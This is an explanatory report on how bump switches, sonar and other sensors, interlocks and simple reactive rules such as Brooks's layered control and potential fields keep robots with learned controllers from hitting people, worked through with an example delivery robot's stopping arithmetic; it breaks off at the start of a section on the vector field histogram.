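# Reactive sensing and safety interlocks for robots run by learned controllers

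## What are reactive sensing, interlocks and learned controllers?

Reactive sensing uses sensor readings to change a robot's movement immediately, without going through a map or plan. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner backs away when its bumper touches a chair leg. An interlock is a mechanism that blocks or stops movement when a stated condition is not met, and it is separate from the software that carries out the robot's task. A learned controller is control software whose behaviour comes from training on data or by trial and error, rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

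Reactive sensing and interlocks are old and fairly well understood. Learned controllers that can handle many tasks in ordinary surroundings are recent, and engineers are now putting them into machines heavy enough to hurt people.

### The loop from sensor to motor

Every robot runs some version of the same loop. Sensors turn a physical quantity into a signal, a computer turns the signal into a command, and motors carry it out. The movement changes what the sensors measure, and the loop starts again.

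The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) describes industrial robots in roughly these terms in its Technical Manual for workplace inspectors. The manual's list of sensors includes two simple ones that are common on mobile robots. A bump switch, which is easy to fit, sits behind a movable bumper and changes state only when the robot touches something. A sonar sends out an ultrasonic pulse and times the echo to measure the distance to an object while it is still some way off. OSHA also separates proximity sensors, which only switch on when an object comes within a set distance, from distance sensors, which output a number. Ultrasonic sensors come in both forms. Software can use a distance reading to slow the robot gradually as an obstacle gets nearer, but with an on/off signal it can do little more than carry on or react.

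### An example robot

An invented delivery robot makes the arithmetic concrete. Nobody sells it, and its figures are round so that the sums are easy to follow.

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Mass | 80 kg |
| Drive | wheels |
| Top speed | 1.5 m/s (a brisk walk) |
| Braking | 1.5 m/s² |
| Sonars | eight, each with a range of 4 m |
| Bumper | 5 cm of travel, with bump switches behind it |
| Main controller | a learned controller that steers from camera images |

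The robot takes 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1 second to brake to a stop from top speed, and covers *v*²/2*a* = 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 m while braking, fifteen times the travel of the bumper. Its kinetic energy at top speed is ½ × 80 × 1.5² = 90 joules, about what it would gain by falling 11 cm.

The 0.75 m is only the braking distance. The full stopping distance also includes how far the robot travels after a hazard becomes detectable, while the sensors and software respond. If the loop runs twenty times a second, the robot travels 7.5 cm between commands, however good the software is.

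### Rules, planners and learned controllers

The simplest link between sensor and motor is a reactive rule, which maps current readings directly to a movement in a fixed way, with no plan and little or no memory. "If the left sonar reads less than 60 cm, turn right" is a complete rule. In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks built whole robots from layers of such behaviour, but a single rule is enough to keep a slow robot from hitting most walls.

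A planner keeps a model of the surroundings, usually a map, and searches it for a path to the goal. The robot follows that path, and the planner searches again when the map changes. This gets the robot out of dead ends where a reactive rule might send it back and forth indefinitely. However, planning takes computing time, and the path will be wrong if the map is wrong. Many robots therefore use a planner to choose the route and reactive rules to respond to whatever they meet along the way.

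A learned controller has a neural network in the middle of the loop. The network computes its outputs from a large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the outputs are useful. In imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce a person's movements from demonstrations, often recorded while the person steers the robot by remote control. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries different actions, often in simulation, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

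Vision-language-action models are the most general learned controllers so far. They take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) also requires that the model generate the control commands itself, which excludes systems in which a network only picks from a set of ready-made skills. The distinction matters for safety because engineers can examine a set of twenty skills one by one, but they have no such set to examine when a model generates commands directly.

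*MANGO* (2026), a paper on the automated testing of these models, describes this formally. At control step *t* the model receives one or more camera images, the instruction, and the robot's state, such as its joint angles. It returns an "action chunk", a sequence of *h* actions from *a*(*t*) to *a*(*t*+*h*−1), so a single observation can determine several movements. How much this matters depends on how many actions the robot carries out before the model processes a new image. Kawaharazuka and colleagues report a top rate of 50 actions a second for one such model, π0. At that rate, 25 actions take half a second, and the example robot at full speed would travel 75 cm while acting on an old image.

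### Avoidance and interlock

Obstacle avoidance and safety stops differ in what happens when the main controller is wrong. Both keep a robot from hitting people, both may use the same kind of sensor, and people often use the terms interchangeably.

Avoidance is handled by the same software that drives the robot to the customer's door, which balances making progress against steering around obstacles such as a bin on the pavement. Avoidance may be a reactive rule, a detour from a planner or a behaviour that a network learned from its training data. In each case, it works only as long as the driving software works. If the example robot's computer freezes when its last command was "forward at 1.5 m/s", avoidance stops working too.

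An interlock can control the motors independently of the driving software. It does not help the robot navigate, and on most trips it does nothing. But when its condition fails, such as when a sonar reads less than a set distance, it cuts or overrides the motor command, and the driving software cannot prevent this. The frozen computer would still be sending "forward", but the motors would no longer respond. OSHA's glossary describes a similar idea, the "limiting device", which stops all robot motion and is independent of the control program. OSHA is less specific about mobile robots. It says they can use obstacle avoidance or collision avoidance to prevent impacts, but does not say whether anything would stop the robot if that software failed.

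The word "interlock" comes from machines that stay in one place. Omron's *interlock device*, a glossary entry that cites the standard ISO 14119, defines it as a device that prevents a machine from operating unless certain conditions hold, such as a closed guard. This covers both a microwave oven, where opening the door switches off the hazard, and a self-cleaning oven, whose door stays locked until the inside has cooled. In Compliance Magazine's *Some Thoughts About Interlocks* tentatively offers a narrower definition that fits only the microwave: a device that automatically makes a hazardous space harmless when someone tries to reach into it. ISO 14119 still mainly concerns guards, and its current edition, the International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (2024), covers interlocking devices "associated with guards".

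A delivery robot has no guard or door. Its hazardous space moves along the pavement with it, and a person can enter that space from any side. The broader definition in *interlocks*, an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, Electropedia, therefore fits better. It defines interlocks as equipment that prevents unsafe operation, protects personnel and prevents hazards. The entry describes a single-channel interlock as one chain of sensor, logic and a final switch such as a relay. A double-channel interlock has two such chains, either of which can prevent the unsafe condition alone.

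A safety mechanism that is independent of the driving software can still depend on other shared parts. If avoidance and the interlock both rely on the same sonar, a failed sonar disables both.

### Safety functions, safe states and stops

Engineers who build interlocks work with a small legal and technical vocabulary, and most of it is stricter than everyday speech.

ISO's 2020 draft of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1 defines a safety function as any function whose failure can immediately make the machine more dangerous. The typical example is stopping when a person is near. Read literally, the definition also covers steering on a moving robot, since a steering failure would immediately raise the risk. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires a safety function to serve a protective measure that eliminates or reduces a risk. For a designer, what matters in practice is whether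 the risk assessment relies on the function. If it relies on avoidance to keep people unhurt, then avoidance is serving as a safety function and has to be as reliable as one. For machinery, that usually means reaching a set performance level, graded from a to e.

A safe state is the condition a machine goes into when something goes wrong. For the example robot, that means standing still, with the motors off on level ground or a brake applied on a slope. According to a note in ISO's draft, in some situations a safe state exists only as long as something keeps controlling the machine. A two-legged robot, for example, falls over when its motors lose power.

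Two kinds of stop bring a robot to its safe state. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a switch, while a sensor triggers a protective stop. Doosan Robotics' manual page *Safety-rated Stop Function* makes the same distinction, listing activated protective equipment as the trigger for a protective stop. ISO's draft describes the protective stop as an interruption that keeps the program logic so that the robot can restart easily, which makes sense for an event that may happen many times a day. Under the European Union's stricter rules for the emergency stop, the stop command must stay in force until somebody deliberately releases the device, and releasing it may permit a restart but must not cause one.

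A machine normally needs both kinds of stop. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires a protective stop and an independent emergency stop on every robot system, and the Machinery Regulation calls emergency stop devices "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". An emergency stop alone could not be relied on to protect a pedestrian whom the example robot is about to hit. The pedestrian would have to notice the robot, find the button and press it within a second or two, and most pedestrians would not know there was a button. The regulation also allows a machine to go without an emergency stop where the device would not lessen the risk. This exception may come to matter for robots that cannot simply switch off.

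Neither text perfectly fits a pavement robot with a learned controller. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current edition of the robot standard, covers only workplaces that exclude the public, so this report uses its vocabulary for the example robot even though the standard does not apply to it. The Machinery Regulation applies more widely and becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) from Pilz, which makes safety equipment. One of the regulation's requirements, aimed at machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", is that the control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space. A limit on movement set outside the controller is a natural way to meet such a rule, because it works without anyone having to predict what the controller will command.

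### What a check can cover

Learned controllers are hard to predict because a robot on a street never gets exactly the same image twice. Some networks include a random step, but many always return the same output for exactly the same image. A July 2026 Mint report on humanoid robots is therefore a little imprecise when it contrasts "deterministic" older industrial robots with "probabilistic" robots that run on artificial intelligence. It describes the older robots as following fixed rules and producing a constant result, and the newer ones as operating on likelihoods.

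Suppose a reactive rule treats each of the example robot's eight sonars as clear or blocked, and the bumper as pressed or not pressed. That gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and an engineer can write down what the motors do in every one of them in an afternoon. A learned controller that takes in a grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Nearly all of those images are noise that no camera will produce, so the count overstates the problem. But nobody has a list of the images that could occur, and road tests only sample them. Inspecting the network helps little. OpenVLA, one of the open models that Kawaharazuka and colleagues review, builds on a language model with seven billion parameters, and no single parameter represents a rule such as "stop for children".

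The 512-row table specifies what the motors do for each combination of readings, but it can't be used to tell whether the readings are correct.

Some companies doubt that parts this simple will be enough. Amit Goel of the chip designer Nvidia said in an article carried by Mint that a humanoid's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to exchange information often and with much more context. Nvidia's system interprets sensor data about possible hazards, stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and otherwise lets it keep working. The wish for more context is understandable, because a robot that stops for harmless changes around it is not much use. But the reason for having the safety system was that it is easy to check, and each bit of interpretation added to it makes checking harder.

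So the question is what simple, checkable parts can guarantee about a machine whose main controller nobody can fully check. For the example robot, the guarantee would have to be roughly that if a sonar or the bumper registers a person early enough, and the interlock then cuts the network off from the motors, the robot stops within a known distance, whatever the network commanded. This approach is attractive because the argument for safety doesn't depend on the network, only on whether the sensors register the person in time, whether the interlock works when needed, and whether a robot standing still is safe.

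## How do bump switches and sonar detect obstacles, and what do they miss?

A safety mechanism can only react to what its sensors detect. A bump switch rarely misses anything that presses on it, but it can't detect a person until the robot touches them. Sonar can detect a person several metres away, but it can miss them because of the angle of a surface or the material of their coat.

A sensor may register an obstacle that isn't there, causing a false stop, or miss a person standing in the robot's path. Designers try to arrange the hardware so that faults lead to false stops, which is fairly easy with a bump switch and much harder with sonar.

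### Bump switches

Safety designers prefer a normally closed bump switch, in which current flows until something presses the bumper and opens the contact. A broken wire, a loose plug or a dead power supply also interrupts the current, so the controller reads any of these as contact and the robot stops. If the switch instead closed the circuit when pressed, a broken wire would keep current from ever flowing, and the controller would go on reading the bumper as free.

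Some faults still go undetected. If the insulation wears away and the two wires touch, current keeps flowing whether or not the bumper is pressed. Current also keeps flowing if the bumper jams. One remedy is to fit two switches with separate wiring and stop the robot when they disagree. Another is to switch the signal off briefly and check that it disappears at the other end of the wire. Sonair, a Norwegian company that makes ultrasonic sensors, does this on the output wires of its safety sensor. According to Sonair's *ADAR One user manual*, the test pulses last 0.4 milliseconds and repeat at least 13 times a second.

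A pressure-sensitive edge does the same job as a bumper with switches, but along a whole strip. It is a hollow rubber profile with two conducting layers inside, separated by an air gap. Pressing anywhere on the strip pushes the layers together and closes the circuit. With this circuit alone, a broken wire would look the same as an untouched strip, so manufacturers join the layers at the far end with a resistor, which keeps a small current flowing through the full length. The usual small current means the strip is intact and nothing is pressing on it, a large current means something is pressing on it, and no current means a wire has broken.

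### Why a bumper limits speed

The example robot's bumper has 5 cm of travel. If the robot touches somebody who is standing still, it has to stop within those 5 cm, or its rigid body will hit them. Suppose the switch, the software and the brakes together take 0.05 s to respond. At speed *v* the robot covers 0.05*v* in that time and then *v*²/(2 × 1.5) = *v*²/3 while braking, so the highest acceptable speed satisfies

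*v*²/3 + 0.05*v* = 0.05

The positive solution is about 0.32 m/s, roughly a fifth of the robot's top speed. At that speed, the robot uses 1.6 cm of the travel while responding and 3.4 cm while braking. Its kinetic energy is about 4 joules, compared with 90 joules at full speed.

Eliminating the delay between contact and braking would raise the speed limit only to 0.39 m/s, and doubling the braking strength would raise it only to 0.42 m/s. At 1.5 m/s, the robot travels 7.5 cm before the brakes start, so the bumper is fully compressed while the robot is still moving at full speed. To stop from that speed using contact alone, the robot would need a bumper with more than 80 cm of travel.

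Even 0.32 m/s only prevents the robot's rigid body from hitting a person who stands still. The bumper still pushes against the person's legs, and someone walking towards the robot uses up the 5 cm much sooner. A low bumper also passes under a table top or a van's raised tailgate, so the upper part of the robot hits the obstacle before the bumper touches anything.

### Timing an echo

In the time *t* that a sonar measures, the sound travels to the object and back, so the distance is

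*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of sound, about 343 m/s at room temperature. An echo from 4 m away, the limit of the example robot's sonars, takes 8 ÷ 343 s, or about 23 milliseconds.

If the sonars have to cover the full 4 m, each one must wait long enough for the previous one's echo to return from that distance before it fires, or the echoes could get mixed up. Eight sonars firing in turn therefore need about 0.19 s for a full round, in which the robot moves 0.28 m at top speed. The robot's control loop runs twenty times a second, so nearly four cycles pass between readings from the same sonar.

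Temperature affects sonar readings because sound travels faster in warm air. Sonair puts the effect at about 2% of the measured distance for every 10 °C. If the software assumes 20 °C and the air is at freezing point, a person 2 m away appears about 7 cm further away. Sonair therefore instructs designers to set the software to the lowest temperature that can occur. In warmer air, the robot then slightly underestimates distances and stops early.

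### Smooth surfaces and soft materials

Ultrasound at 40 kHz, a common frequency for robot sonars, has a wavelength of about 8.6 mm. Surfaces with bumps much smaller than this reflect the sound as a mirror reflects light. Sonair counts any surface with a roughness below one millimetre as smooth, and *Mobile Robot Sonar for Target Localization and Classification* includes smooth walls, bookcases, desks and chairs among these mirror-like surfaces.

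A sonar can miss a flat surface that the robot approaches at an angle. A sonar with a 30° cone gets a direct echo from a flat wall only if the wall is within about 15° of facing it squarely. If the example robot drives towards a shop window at 45°, the pulse from its front sonar bounces away along the street. The sonar then receives either no echo or one that has also bounced off a parked car, which makes the robot calculate a distance that is far too long. Another sonar that faces the glass may still detect it.

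Missing echoes also caused trouble for a warehouse robot that drove between rows of steel drums on pallets. Borenstein, Wehe and colleagues (1995), in *Mobile Robot Navigation in Narrow Aisles with Ultrasonic Sensors*, describe how a broken pallet could expose the curved surface of a drum, which reflected the pulse away, so the sonar reported no wall. Such a gap in the readings normally meant the end of the aisle. The researchers made the robot slow down whenever a gap appeared, and let it turn only after two sonars had each reported "no wall" three times in a row. That works well at their robot's normal speed of 20 cm/s, but a robot moving at 1.5 m/s has much less time to collect repeated readings.

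Sonar detects people more easily than windows in one respect, because a leg is round and some part of it always faces the sensor. But the strength of the echo depends on how much of the surface around that point is nearly flat, so a thin leg returns less sound than a thick one. Sonair warns that, for the same reason, a large box with a sharp corner pointing at the sensor may return only as much sound as a cylinder with the corner's radius.

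Soft materials are a problem at any angle because they absorb the pulse. Sonair lists open-cell foam, rough fibrous materials and feathered fabrics, and warns that fur or fake fur clothing can make a person harder to detect. It requires tests for the particular application where people might wear such clothing, as they clearly might on a pavement in winter.

### Wide beams and close objects

A sonar measures distance much better than direction. The Polaroid sensors on the warehouse robot were accurate to about half a centimetre at short range, but each sent its pulse into a 30° cone. At 2 m, that cone is about 1.1 m wide, and a detected object could be anywhere across it. *The Vector Field Histogram* (Borenstein and Koren, 1991) puts the resulting uncertainty in the position of an edge at 10 to 50 cm. A robot approaching an open door may therefore detect the door frame and treat the whole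 doorway as blocked.

Borenstein and colleagues pointed two sonars straight at the walls, so that their robot could steer by distance alone, without having to work out the direction of an echo. The robot was 64 cm wide and drove through aisles 91 cm wide, which left about 14 cm on each side. This works in a warehouse, where the walls are in known places, but a person can approach a delivery robot from any direction.

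Sonar also fails at very short range. The outgoing pulse would trigger the sonar's own receiver, so the electronics switch the receiver off during transmission. On the research robot Yamabico-11, the pulse lasted half a millisecond, in which sound travels about 17 cm (Lochner, 1994, *Analysis and Improvement of an Ultrasonic Sonar System*). Because the sound travels to the obstacle and back, the shortest distance the robot could measure in theory was half that, about 8.6 cm. The time the circuits needed to settle raised it to 9.6 cm in practice.

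The standard Polaroid sensors had a much longer minimum range of 41 cm. They reported anything closer as 41 cm away, or sometimes as unpredictably farther because the sound had gone back and forth twice. With such a sensor, a rule to stop when the reading drops below 40 cm would never trigger, even with a child directly in front of it. The threshold has to be above the minimum range, and something else, such as a bumper, has to detect obstacles closer than that.

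### Gaps and crosstalk

If the example robot's eight sonars are evenly spaced around it, they point 45° apart. With cones 30° wide, that leaves a 15° gap between neighbouring cones. The gap is 26 cm wide at a distance of 1 m, easily enough for a leg, and about half a metre wide at 2 m. The edges of a real cone are not sharp, so a large hard object in a gap may still return an echo, but not reliably. Some safety filters, which check each command before it reaches the motors, have a proof that accounts for such gaps, but a simple rule acting on the raw readings doesn't account for them.

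Adding more sonars would close the gaps, but firing them all in turn would take longer. According to Borenstein and colleagues, general-purpose robots usually had a ring of 24, spaced 15° apart, which is enough for complete coverage. A round of 24 would take 0.56 s, and the example robot would travel 0.84 m in that time, so the readings would be too old to be of much use at full speed.

Several sonars can also fire at once. Lochner describes how the designers of Yamabico-11 divided its twelve sonars into three groups of four, with the sonars in each group pointing 90° apart. For the example robot, two such groups would cut a round from 0.19 s to about 0.05 s. The risk is crosstalk, where one sonar picks up another's pulse. Pointing the sonars in different directions helps, but sound can still bounce between walls and reach the wrong sonar. The robot then usually registers a phantom obstacle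 and makes a false stop.

Johann Borenstein and Yoram Koren's 1995 paper, *Error Eliminating Rapid Ultrasonic Firing for Mobile Robot Obstacle Avoidance*, describes a way to recognise crosstalk. The delay before each sonar fires changes from one round to the next, and the software compares consecutive readings from the same sonar. Suppose sonar B picks up a pulse 10 ms after sonar A sent it. If B fired 4 ms after A, it measures 6 ms, which corresponds to an object 1.03 m away. If B fires 6 ms after A in the next round, it measures 4 ms, and the object seems to have jumped to 0.69 m. A real object would have given almost the same reading twice, so the software discards both readings.

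Borenstein and Koren reported that this reduced false readings by a factor of ten to a hundred and let the sonars fire five to ten times faster than usual. Their robot drove at up to 1 m/s through a course of closely spaced poles, each 8 mm thick. This was impressive for sonar because thin poles return weak echoes. But the poles were round, so some part of each one always faced the robot. The test is therefore little evidence of how well the method detects windows at an angle, since firing faster doesn't help when a surface sends no echo back.

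### Infrared, drop sensors and laser scanners

Infrared proximity sensors shine invisible light forwards and measure how much comes back. They are cheap and small, and respond much faster than sonar because light travels faster than sound. However, black clothing reflects little of the light, clear glass lets most of it through, and bright sunlight can overwhelm the receiver.

A drop sensor is usually an infrared sensor that points at the floor and triggers when the reflection disappears, for example at the top of a staircase. Forward-facing sonar and bumpers miss such an edge because there is nothing in front of them. A very dark carpet can also make the reflection disappear and cause a false stop. The bigger limitation is that the sensor detects an edge only once the sensor is above it. If the sensor is 10 cm ahead of the front wheels, the robot has to stop within 10 cm. Using that distance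 instead of 5 cm in the bumper calculation gives a top speed of only 0.48 m/s.

Factories usually use safety laser scanners to protect people from mobile robots. These scanners sweep a laser beam around in a flat plane and time the reflected light, and they measure direction much more precisely than sonar. In *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified* (Wessling, 2026), Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, says the plane is usually at about leg height, so a scanner detects a person's legs but misses overhanging shelves and the upper body of someone leaning towards the robot. Sandven sells a competing product, but this limitation follows directly from scanning in a single plane. He acknowledges that the scanners protect people, but says dust, glare and glass also cause problems for optical sensors.

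### Safety-rated 3D ultrasonic sensors

Sonair's ADAR One is designed to avoid several problems of ordinary sonar. It sends each pulse out in all directions in front of it, and an array of receivers picks up the echoes. An echo from the left reaches the left-hand receivers slightly earlier, and the sensor calculates the direction from these timing differences. It covers its whole field of view 13 to 18 times a second, so it doesn't need a ring of sonars that fire in turn.

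Sonair's *ADAR One Technical Datasheet* (2026) gives an angular precision of about 3° for objects within 45° of straight ahead, falling to worse than 10° at the sides. At a distance of 2 m, 3° corresponds to about 10 cm. The claimed detection ranges depend on the target:

| Target | Smallest diameter | Claimed range | Angle from straight ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso | 155 mm | 3 m | up to 75° |
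| Leg | 70 mm | 2.5 m | up to 60° |
| Hard cylinder | 30 mm | 3 m | up to 60° |

Sonair tested the torso and leg figures with cylinders wrapped in two layers of corduroy, to represent everyday clothing. The sensor takes at least 112 ms to respond, and in that time the example robot would travel 17 cm at full speed. Settings that reduce false stops can raise the response time to as much as 539 ms, in which the robot would travel 81 cm.

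The *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) from the testing and certification company exida, dated 29 June, rates the sensor at performance level d, the second-highest of five grades, and at safety integrity level 2 on the separate IEC 61508 scale. It lists an average of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 760 years for a single sensor and roughly 1.3 a year across a thousand sensors running day and night.

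This figure covers faults inside the sensor. exida lists 2,801 dangerous faults per billion hours that the sensor would detect in itself and 150 that it would not, and the failure rate is based on the 150. If a working sensor gets no echo from a fur coat, that does not count as a fault. The certified safety function only covers people and objects "larger than the device's detection capability", so the evidence for what the sensor can detect comes from the tests with cylinders.

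Those tests were partly new. Sandven told Wessling that IEC 61496, the standard for this type of protective device, defines its tests for light, and that Sonair had to restate them for sound with the help of a newer standard, IEC 62998. exida reviewed the result, but there is much less experience with such tests than with those for laser scanners. Sonair's claim that ADAR One is the first ultrasonic sensor to comply with the international standards probably needs to be limited to 3D sensors or to the particular standards Sonair used, because Pepperl+Fuchs markets an ultrasonic system, USi-safety, for preventing collisions at the fork tips of driverless forklifts.

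The manual limits how the example robot can use the sensor. Sonair certified the sensor's detection capability for indoor use only, and a manufacturer who wants to use it outdoors has to show that it is safe in each case. The leg test represents people older than 14, so it doesn't show that the sensor would detect a small child. The robot must not turn faster than 30° a second relative to the objects around it, so a right-angled turn takes at least three seconds. Water droplets on the sensor can make it switch to its safe state, so the robot might stop often in the rain.

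The sensor also has blind spots at close range. If one extends between 18 and 50 cm in the direction of travel, Sonair recommends that the robot give a warning signal before it restarts and drive at no more than 0.3 m/s, almost the same speed as the bumper allows, until it has crossed the blind spot.

False stops are a safety problem even when each one is harmless, because operators who face them frequently may bypass or disable the device, as Sonair's manual warns. One cause is interference between sensors. Sonair expects none between sensors at least 10 m apart, but closer sensors may force each other into the safe state unless they use different transmission codes, of which there are four.

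## How do simple rules turn sensor readings into avoidance?

The simplest avoidance rule needs only a bump switch: when the bumper touches something, the robot stops, backs up and turns. At the 0.3 m/s that its bumper allows, the example robot could follow this program:

```
repeat 20 times a second:
    if the bumper touches something:
        stop
        drive backwards for 20 cm
        turn right by a random angle between 60° and 120°
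    otherwise:
        drive forwards at 0.3 m/s
```

The angle is random because a robot that always turned by 90° could keep bouncing between the same few walls. The program also has a flaw. Reversing 20 cm takes two thirds of a second, and if the computer waits for the movement to finish, it skips thirteen rounds of sensor readings, so the robot would keep reversing even if a child were standing behind it.

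Programmers usually give the robot a few named states, such as "driving", "backing up" and "turning", and have the program check the sensors in every state. The program only has to store the current state and when that state began. This kind of program is called a finite state machine. Rodney Brooks built a whole control system out of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### Brooks's layered robot

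Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, describes a robot about 43 cm wide with a ring of twelve sonars. Flynn and Brooks (1987), in *MIT Mobile Robots*, give its name as Allen. Most of the processing took place on a separate computer, which exchanged data with the robot by radio. The lowest layer of the control system keeps the robot from touching anything, and consists of six modules:

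| Module | Function |
|---|---|
| Sonar | discards invalid readings and turns the rest into a map of the obstacles around the robot |
| Collide | sends a halt message when the map has an object dead ahead |
| Feelforce | treats each detected object as a push away from it, and adds up the pushes |
| Runaway | sends a command to turn and drive away when the total push is large enough |
| Turn | turns the robot on the spot, then passes the command on to Forward |
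| Forward | drives the robot a set distance, but stops early if a halt message arrives |

Turn ignores new commands until the whole movement has ended. While the robot is driving forwards, only a halt message can change what it does.

This halt works the opposite way to a normally closed bump switch. Collide has to send a message to stop the robot, and without one the robot keeps driving. Brooks mentions that messages between modules got lost quite often. A lost message does little harm in ordinary driving because a newer one soon follows, but if the connection between Collide and Forward broke, Forward would keep driving the robot as if the path were clear.

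Brooks left this layer unchanged and added others on top. In the second layer, a module called Wander generates a new heading about every ten seconds. Another module, Avoid, combines this heading with the push from Feelforce, so the robot roughly follows the heading but veers around obstacles. The third layer looks for distant free space and drives the robot towards it. Brooks intended to find this space with stereo cameras, but was still using sonar when he wrote the paper.

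With only the lowest layer running, Allen moved to a large empty space and stayed there until somebody approached. Two people could herd it almost anywhere, including through doors and between rows of disk drives. With all three layers running, it went around people who walked in front of it and still reached its destination. If a delivery robot retreated from people the way Allen did with only its lowest layer, they could easily herd it into the road.

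Allen ran for several hours without hitting a fixed or moving obstacle, although Brooks notes that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. He acknowledged that a fast enough object or a very cluttered room might cause a collision. The test was also short, and even five hours without a collision would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an average of one collision every 100 minutes.

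### Why layers are not an interlock

Higher layers in Brooks's design can suppress lower ones, which means replacing their messages. When Avoid sends a command, that command replaces Runaway's. Brooks doesn't describe anything that suppresses the halt message, but the design would allow it, because a higher layer can override any input to a lower one.

Suppression ends after a set time, so the lower layer takes over again if a higher layer crashes and sends nothing. But a learned controller that kept sending wrong commands would also keep suppressing Runaway. The layers therefore work for driving the robot, but an interlock needs the simple layer to override the complicated one.

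Roboticists also had this problem in ordinary driving. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who had worked with Brooks's design and found that the low level sometimes ought to override the higher ones. Hartley also found that small changes to the low-level behaviours or the vehicle could require redesigning the whole controller, because the upper layers interfered with the inner workings of the lower ones. This would be a serious drawback for a safety mechanism, which engineers want to check once and then leave alone.

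### Obstacles that push and a goal that pulls

Feelforce is an example of a potential field method, in which obstacles push the robot away and, in most versions, a goal pulls it closer. Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, describe a version that also uses past readings. It divides the floor into cells 10 cm square and gives each one a certainty value, which rises whenever a sonar reading places an object there. Each cell in a window of 33 by 33 cells around the robot pushes it away with a force

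*F* = *k* × *C* / *d*²

where *C* is the certainty value, *d* is the distance from the cell to the robot's centre, and *k* is a constant. The goal pulls with the same force from any distance. The software adds up all the forces and steers the robot in the direction of the total.

Suppose the goal is straight ahead and pulls the robot with a force of 1, and *k* is 0.05. A single cell with a certainty of 10 lies 1 m away, 45° to the left. It pushes the robot with a force of 0.05 × 10 / 1² = 0.5, which is 0.35 backwards and 0.35 to the right. The net forward force is 0.65, so the robot steers about 29° to the right. If the cell is only 0.71 m away, the push doubles to 1, and the robot steers about 67° to the right.

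If the same cell lies straight ahead, the push and the pull cancel out at 0.71 m. *Robot Navigation with Potential Fields* (Hellström, 2011) describes a version in which speed is proportional to the total force, so the robot stops there. That is good if the obstacle is a person, but not if it is a lamp post in front of the customer's door.

The formula doesn't take the robot's speed into account. Suppose somebody steps out 1 m in front of the example robot's centre while it is moving at 1.5 m/s. The robot needs 0.75 m to brake, so it would hit them unless its front is less than 25 cm from its centre. It would also start braking late, because the certainty value begins low and the first reading has little effect. The robot would travel another 0.56 m during two more rounds of sonar readings.

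Hellström criticises the method for assuming that a robot can change its speed and direction instantly, and for treating the robot and the obstacles as points, so that their edges can collide while their centres are still well apart.

### Four failures of potential fields

Koren and Borenstein tested their method on CARMEL, a robot that weighed about 125 kg, had a sensor ring 0.8 m across and drove at up to 0.8 m/s. They switched off its sonars and entered the obstacles into the grid by hand so that they could repeat each run exactly. Sensor errors therefore cannot explain the failures, which occurred with an accurate map and the robot's real motors and delays.

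A robot that drives into a dead end, such as a U-shaped obstacle, can get stuck or keep circling. The lamp post is a minimal example because the forces cancel at a point that isn't the goal.

**Closely spaced obstacles.** The two sides of a doorway both push the robot back, and their combined force points straight away from the opening. With the constants above, if the door posts are 1 m apart and the robot's centre is half a metre from the opening, each post pushes with a force of 1. Their combined force is 1.41, which is stronger than the goal's pull, so the robot turns away from a door it might have fitted through.

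A robot can oscillate beside an obstacle such as a wall. When it gets too close, the push away from the wall grows and the robot steers away. The steering takes time to respond, so the robot moves too far away, the push weakens and the goal pulls it back towards the wall. In one run, the robot CARMEL drove fairly straight along a wall until a break in the wall's line set off this cycle.

The grid makes the steering even less steady. According to Borenstein and Koren, the push can change sharply when the robot moves from one cell to the next. A cell 0.5 m away pushes about 44% harder than one 0.6 m away. They smoothed the steering signal to reduce the jumps, but this delayed the robot's response to unexpected obstacles.

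**Oscillation in corridors.** With a wall on each side, the robot can swing from one to the other. Koren and Borenstein found that the motion is stable only if

*L*ⁿ⁺¹ > 2*nW*ⁿ*V*(*T* + *τ*)*f*

In the tests, the robot's width *W* was 0.8 m and its speed *V* was 0.8 m/s. The time *T* between steering commands was 0.065 s, and the steering motor's lag *τ* was 0.3 s. The exponent *n* of the distance in the force formula was 2, and *f*, the strength of the push relative to the pull, was 0.8.

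*L* must be the distance from the robot's centre to either wall, because the condition follows from the paper's steering equations only if it is. If the robot strays a small distance *x* from the centre line, the nearer wall is *L* − *x* away and the other *L* + *x*. The difference between the walls' pushes, relative to the pull of the goal, is then about 2*nW*ⁿ*fx*/*L*ⁿ⁺¹. A narrow corridor therefore turns a small error into a large steering correction. The motion becomes unstable when the correction per metre of error, multiplied by the speed and the total delay, exceeds 1.

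With the paper's values, *L*³ must exceed 0.598, so *L* must be above about 0.84 m. A robot 0.8 m wide would need a corridor about 1.7 m wide. This fits Borenstein and Koren's experience that the method usually worked if obstacles were at least 1.8 m apart. In the narrow corridor of the 1991 test, a jutting section of wall started the oscillation, and the run ended in a collision.

The 1.7 m limit is rough because the analysis simplifies the steering and uses an average for *f*, which varied during the runs. But the formula helps explain why slow tests can be misleading. With the other values unchanged, a robot would need a corridor 0.9 m wide at 0.12 m/s and 2.1 m wide at the example robot's 1.5 m/s. Koren and Borenstein complained that researchers who relied on simulations or slow robots were missing these problems.

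Weakening the push would reduce the oscillation, but Koren and Borenstein had set *f* so that CARMEL just barely avoided a small obstacle, about 40 cm square, when it approached head-on at full speed. With a weaker push, the robot would have hit the obstacle. They gave up potential fields and developed a different method.

### The vector field histogram

Borenstein and Koren's replacement, the vector field histogram, keeps the grid but looks for open directions instead of adding up forces. It works in five steps:

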